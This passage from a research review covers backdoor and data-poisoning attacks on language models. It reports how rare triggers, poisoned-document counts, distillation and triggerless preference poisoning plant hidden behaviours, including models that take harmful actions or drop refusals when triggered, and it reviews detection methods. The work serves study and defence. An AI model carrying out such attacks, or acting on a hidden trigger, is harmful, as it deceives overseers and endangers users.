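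The rarest trigger isn't always the easiest to learn. The nullomer had no natural occurrences, yet both models needed more poison to learn it than to learn the CTCF site. This may be because the attacker's continuation for the nullomer was a more complicated pattern than the single repeated letter that followed the CTCF site.

### Rare in which data?

A token can be rare in one dataset and common in another. Beniwal and colleagues classed "Google" as rare because it occurred fewer than 50 times in their training data, but the models had almost certainly seen it many times during pretraining on large collections of general text. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers and had a 100% success rate on film reviews. Those names are presumably rare in film reviews but not in business news.

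The same is true of the symbols that worked on OpenFlamingo. Brackets and asterisks are rare in questions about photographs but common in code and in the markup that formats web pages and documents. Pretraining on code and web pages exposes a language model to these symbols many times, so rarity in pretraining can't explain why they worked. They may instead have been rare in the instruction-tuning data, or the particular sequence may have been rare even though each symbol was common.

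Wang and colleagues tested a trigger whose only fixed parts were common symbols, the slashes and asterisks that mark comments in code. The computer-written code between these marks differed in each poisoned example. This trigger succeeded less often than the fixed line of code and more often activated the backdoor by accident, on up to 1.2% of clean examples at the highest poisoning rate. The changing text probably explains much of the difference, but ordinary code contains comment marks too, so the marks couldn't reliably identify a poisoned example.

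Learning a trigger depends on how often the token appears in the data that the model sees alongside the poison, while persistence depends on how often it appears in later clean data. Pretraining could still have some influence, because it determines what the model already associates with a token, but none of these studies varied pretraining frequency on its own.

### Embeddings, length and position

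Apart from the lack of competing examples, rare tokens may succeed because their embeddings lie far from those of ordinary words, which would make them easy for later layers to recognise. The evidence for this is thin. Shen and colleagues compared three nonsense words and found that the embedding had some effect, but less than the choice of output numbers. Beniwal and colleagues report that texts with a trigger stayed close to their clean versions in the models' internal representations.

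Tests with six mathematical symbols, such as ≈ and ⊗, also show that an unusual symbol isn't enough to make a reliable trigger. Shen and colleagues examined a public model that other researchers had backdoored with an earlier method, NeuBA. After fine-tuning, one symbol succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the other five succeeded only 6.5% to 29.8% of the time. With Shen and colleagues' own method, the same six symbols succeeded 59.8% to 98.7% of the time, so the training method evidently made a large difference.

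A trigger can also work without any change to its embedding. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained working backdoors into small language models while keeping every embedding fixed. The triggers were two-word phrases such as "Quartz ledger:", so the models had to learn combinations of existing tokens.

The effect of a trigger's length is easier to separate from that of its rarity. Wang and colleagues added one to ten words of similar frequency to their line of code. With only five poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the average success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for one to five added words and 29.6% for six to ten. A difference of one or two words had no reliable effect. On OpenFlamingo, twelve random letters also worked much better than six.

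Shen and colleagues found no clear effect of trigger length when they compared words of one to nine tokens. They used thousands of poisoned examples for each trigger, so even short triggers may have been easy to learn. A longer trigger may help mainly when there are few poisoned examples.

Trigger position seems to matter less in text than for image patches. Kurita and colleagues repeated their attack on film reviews five times with the triggers in different random positions, and it succeeded every time. But the triggers had also appeared in random positions during poisoning, so the model could learn that position was irrelevant, which it wouldn't learn from a patch that is always in the same corner. The success rate was also at its maximum, so the test couldn't have detected a small effect of position.

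The surrounding text can matter more than the trigger's position. Shen and colleagues needed one insertion of a nonsense word, on average, to change the classification of short film reviews, but about five or six for the longer emails in two collections. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because IMDb reviews were nearly as long as the emails in one collection and needed only 1.53 insertions on average. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals, such as repeated offers of quick money. This fits the idea that a trigger must outweigh the ordinary content to change the model's answer.

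### Detecting rare triggers

The features that make a rare token easy to learn can also expose it. One way to find it is to measure perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p_i)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10. Inserting a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 28, if the other probabilities stay the same. Inserting a misplaced "the" with a probability of one in a hundred raises it only to about 12.

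In a 200-token text, the same nonsense word raises perplexity only from 10 to 10.6, so a filter would need to check each token or short passage separately. Such a filter would also flag some names, misspellings and foreign words, and would be much less useful against a trigger made of common words in a natural order.

A triggered model's output, by contrast, can be suspicious because its perplexity is unusually low. In the DNA study, the unpoisoned Evo 2 model had a perplexity of about 3.1 to 3.4 on its continuations of triggered sequences. The poisoned models had a perplexity of about 1.01, which means they gave nearly every letter they generated a probability close to 1.

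A defender who can run the model can also test the vocabulary directly. Kurita and colleagues inserted each word into a sample of texts, recorded how often it changed the model's answer, and plotted the result against the word's frequency. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words with an unusually strong effect. They were harder to see in the spam model, where the attack was weaker. Li and colleagues point out that this search takes far more computation when the trigger is a combination of tokens.

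Poisoned examples can be harder to find in the training data when there are few of them. Wang and colleagues recommend checking rare tokens first, but they also tested spectral signatures, a common defence that flags examples with unusual internal representations. They report that it detected none of the poisoned examples at very low poisoning rates.

Other methods compare a suspect model's weights with those of the original. Khilar describes an earlier defence that measures how far each word's embedding has moved and adjusts for the word's frequency. It separated triggers clearly from ordinary words in BERT, but it can't work if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged.

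Khilar's own method instead examines the weights of the network's early layers, which process the embeddings. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each vocabulary token's usual internal representation. Some tokens tend to score high even in unrelated clean models, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. The token with the most unusual score is the suspected trigger.

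The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, without running the suspect models. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The 14 models used six trigger phrases, all made of real words, so the result doesn't show that the method would find "cf" or a string of brackets. Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined. Khilar tested only models with up to half a billion parameters on one artificial task, and an attacker who knows how the method works can defeat it.

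## More clean data and distillation

In the DNA experiments, the trigger token also occurred naturally in clean data, and those occurrences counteracted the poisoned examples. Adding clean data that never contains the trigger adds no such occurrences, so a larger clean dataset should give little protection against a rare trigger. In distillation, however, rare triggers should be less likely than common ones to transfer to the student, because its training text seldom contains them.

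### A constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare string of characters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 of these documents, and the researchers trained every combination three times.

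The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the perplexity of the text after the trigger rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

The larger models were trained on far more clean data, because the researchers followed a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how the poisoning rate falls as the clean data grows and the number of poisoned tokens stays the same.

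| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Training tokens per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 619,000 |

Poisoning the largest model took no more than 250 documents. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, it would have taken about 5,400 to match the smallest model's share of 0.0035%.

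Model size and clean data grow together in this table, so the dilution might be offset if larger models learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues note that larger models do learn more from each example. But the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and the backdoor was about as strong each time. At those sizes, a fourfold change in clean data alone made little difference.

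A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They also poisoned copies of Pythia about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and just before the end. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches of poisoned data, so the amount of clean data a model had already seen hardly affected how quickly it learned the backdoor.

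### What clean data can contradict

The number may be constant because clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns about a rare trigger, whereas it would for a common one. Suppose a word occurs naturally once in every 100,000 tokens, and an attacker adds 250 poisoned occurrences.

| Trigger | Natural occurrences in 12 billion tokens | Poisoned share of occurrences | Natural occurrences in 260 billion tokens | Poisoned share of occurrences |
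|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 120,000 | 0.2% | 2.6 million | 0.01% |
| A string absent from clean text | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The poisoned share of the whole dataset falls in both rows, but the poisoned share of the trigger's occurrences falls only for the word. Applied to text, the density theory's condition predicts that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough only when clean text rarely or never contains the trigger. For a common word, the number needed should rise as the dataset grows.

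Souly and colleagues did not test that prediction. Their main experiments used the rare string, and the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments used a phrase of three unusual Latin words. Their results fit the explanation, but testing it would also require trying a common trigger with several amounts of clean data. Koilakos and colleagues argue that a word like "the" would make a poor trigger because so much ordinary text contains it, but their experiments compared DNA triggers rather than amounts of clean data.

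Clean data can also weaken a backdoor when it doesn't contain the trigger, as happened to the "cf" backdoor in BERT with faster fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. The lack of contradicting examples may therefore explain why the model learns the trigger so easily, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will last.

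The type of clean data matters too. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the ASR, which suggests that unrelated clean data barely weaken the attack. The examples that most directly opposed the attack were harmful requests followed by refusals, and their number always matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

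In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In 161 runs, they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to take a hidden harmful action when the system date reached a certain year. They varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than the one on Llama.

A year is ordinary text, but all the clean examples had earlier dates, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the link between the trigger year and the harmful action. The result is therefore compatible with the rarity explanation.

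The clean examples did affect how precisely the model responded to the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models that learned the backdoor also took the harmful action on more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and that further clean training quickly corrected this. Clean data can thus make a model respond more precisely to the trigger without removing the backdoor.

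### Two triggers through later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report results that suggest a backdoor triggered by a rare string does not survive later training better than one triggered by an ordinary string. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

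One trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Both were meant to make the agent issue a harmful command. The researchers generated 32 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the command. The table gives the largest model's average ASR over three training runs, with the range in brackets, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

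| After | Rare string | Ordinary path |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.4% (0.2–0.7%) | 30.2% (1.3–85.0%) |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 13.1% (5.6–22.5%) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7%) |
| Training on human preferences | 13.8% (6.9–24.2%) | 91.3% (82.5–97.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |

Scores were low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. From the first fine-tuning stage to the last stage, the rare string lost about a fifth of its average effect and the ordinary path lost none, but the loss is small compared with the differences between runs. The main difference between the triggers was already there after fine-tuning, so the table is better evidence of how strong each backdoor was than of how well it lasted.

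After the last stage, the rare string also had lower rates than the ordinary path in the two smaller models, at 2.1% and 4.0% compared with 13.1% and 51.9%. The gap remains when counting each response separately. In the largest model, 1.8% of responses to the rare string contained the harmful command, compared with 50.9% of responses to the ordinary path.

However, the researchers tested the rare and common triggers in different kinds of prompt, so this isn't a clean comparison. The rare string appeared in text attached to an unrelated routine task, and the researchers excluded tasks such as downloading or installing software. The paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where the harmful command looks more like something the user might want. Models trained without poison never issued the command in either case, so the prompts alone didn't cause it, but the setup requests may have made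 a poisoned model more likely to issue it.

The paths look ordinary, but paths with that company's name could be rare on the web, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often they occur in the pretraining data. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that were absent from the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern, whereas the rare string was always the same. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to put both triggers in the same prompts and count how often each occurs in the clean data.

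Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates for the rare string in the largest model, training only once at each rate. The final ASR was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the increase from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance. They also trained each unpoisoned comparison model only once.

The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, and these tests can't show which of the two matters. Even the lowest rate meant 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. The behaviours and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the number of documents needed to create a backdoor is clearly a poor guide to the number needed for it to survive everything a developer does afterwards.

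### Why distillation favours common tokens

In all these experiments, later training started from the poisoned model's weights, just as the Swedish traffic-sign classifier reused layers from the American one. In distillation, the student model receives none of its teacher's weights, so a backdoor can reach it only through the texts used to train it.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six backdoored versions of Llama 2 made by other researchers. Each backdoor was supposed to make the model answer harmful requests. De Muri's team used each version as the teacher for a clean Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters, with instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the teacher's written answers.

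The table shows how often the models answered 300 harmful requests.

| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase stating the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A mention of a certain company | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
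| A string at the end of the request | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

Most of the teachers' backdoors were fairly weak, which could help explain why they didn't transfer. But the last one worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and had almost no effect in the student. The largest difference a trigger made in any student was three percentage points, or nine answers out of 300.

De Muri and colleagues found the trigger tokens in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Two of the triggers, the year and the company, are ordinary text, but like the odd strings, they rarely occur in this dataset.

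The researchers then used their own backdoor and directly varied how often its trigger's tokens appeared in the distillation data. They removed every Alpaca instruction containing any of these tokens, trained a student on the rest, and repeated the distillation while gradually putting the instructions back. The more of these instructions the dataset contained, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. This happened both for a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests and for one that made it reply in French.

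Their explanation is that a trigger token can shift the teacher's probabilities without visibly changing its answer. Suppose the teacher normally gives French words a 0.01% chance of starting its reply, but a 1% chance when the token is present. About 99 of 100 replies still start in English, so someone reading them would probably notice nothing. But a student that matches the probabilities is trained towards 1% every time the token appears. After thousands of examples, it can learn to associate the token with French.

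A student trained only on the written replies would get much less information, since about one reply in 100 would start in French. Frequency and transfer might therefore be less closely related in that kind of distillation, which De Muri and colleagues did not examine.

A trigger's frequency thus has opposite effects at the two stages. While the teacher is learning the backdoor, natural occurrences of the trigger counteract the poison. During distillation, the teacher produces the outputs, so natural occurrences become examples of its altered behaviour. The relevant frequency at this stage is the one in the distillation dataset. In the French test, triggers chosen from mathematical text transferred poorly through datasets on other subjects.

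Some students' high success rates overstate how much of the backdoor they acquired. When a backdoored Qwen2.5 model taught a smaller one, the student answered 63.3% of harmful requests when they contained the trigger, but also 45.3% when they didn't. A Mistral student taught by Llama 2 answered 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. In these cases, the effect of distillation was mostly or entirely to weaken the student's safety training in general.

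The French test gave clearer results. In the same three teacher-student pairings (Qwen with Qwen, Llama with Llama, and Llama with Mistral), the students replied in French 49.7% to 68.6% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% without it. The Mistral student had the highest rate with the trigger. A backdoor can therefore pass between model families through distillation, even though the older backdoors failed to pass between two versions of the same model.

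### Poisoning without a trigger

Because a backdoor depends on a trigger, most clean data can be irrelevant to it. Other poisoning attacks have no trigger and try to change a model's behaviour everywhere. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Ronald Reagan, to write short answers to general questions. They removed answers that openly referred to the subject of the preference and trained other models on the rest.

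The preference still appeared in most of the students. The researchers asked each student about its favourites and counted how often it named the subject. With text written by Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74% of its answers, Qwen3-14B in 96% and Gemma 4 12B in 6%. The figures for Catholicism were 40%, 12% and 38%. Models trained on clean answers never named either.

Transfer between model families is surprising here because, as Draganov and colleagues note, subliminal learning largely fails when the two models come from different families. In that earlier effect, a student model picks up its teacher's preferences from unrelated text such as strings of numbers. To explain their own result, they suggest that models of all families learn during pretraining to associate certain wording and framing with the same subjects, but they have not identified which features of the text carry the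 preference.

The students learned from text alone, so text can pass something on without obviously mentioning it. The lack of obvious mentions also makes the poison hard to filter. A language model that knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was promoting flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Questioning the finished models was more informative. A judge found something suspicious in every evaluation of the models with a hidden preference, but also in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model.

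Draganov and colleagues report that the poisoning's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In tests on Gemma 3 with Catholicism as the subject, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, a share of 40% in both cases.

Clean data may dilute an untriggered preference but not the effect of a rare trigger, which would plausibly explain the contrast with Souly and colleagues. If a model's general tone reflects the average of its training answers, adding 5,000 neutral answers dilutes the preference because they train the model to respond neutrally to the same kinds of question. They would not train its response to a trigger string that none of them contains.

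One result from Draganov and colleagues fits this account. They combined poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, with answers to questions that have few reasonable answers. The preference was stronger when the second group was also poisoned than when it was clean. The clean answers may have counteracted the preference, but the poisoned ones may also have strengthened it slightly, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

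The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in much more than the trigger. Souly and colleagues taught models to produce gibberish, change language or comply with harmful requests, while Draganov and colleagues taught them a subtle preference. The poisoned share of the training data was 40% in the Gemma 3 comparison but as low as 0.00016% in the largest pretraining run. The type of question also mattered. Training on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended questions made the model name Catholicism more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for answers to moderately open-ended questions.

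A direct test would be to train one model family to have the same preference with and without a rare trigger, adding more clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. If the hypothesis is right, the extra data should weaken the untriggered preference but not the one with the rare trigger. A preference triggered by a common word should weaken by an intermediate amount. Draganov and colleagues built a triggered version, in which mentioning Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, but they trained it on only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples.
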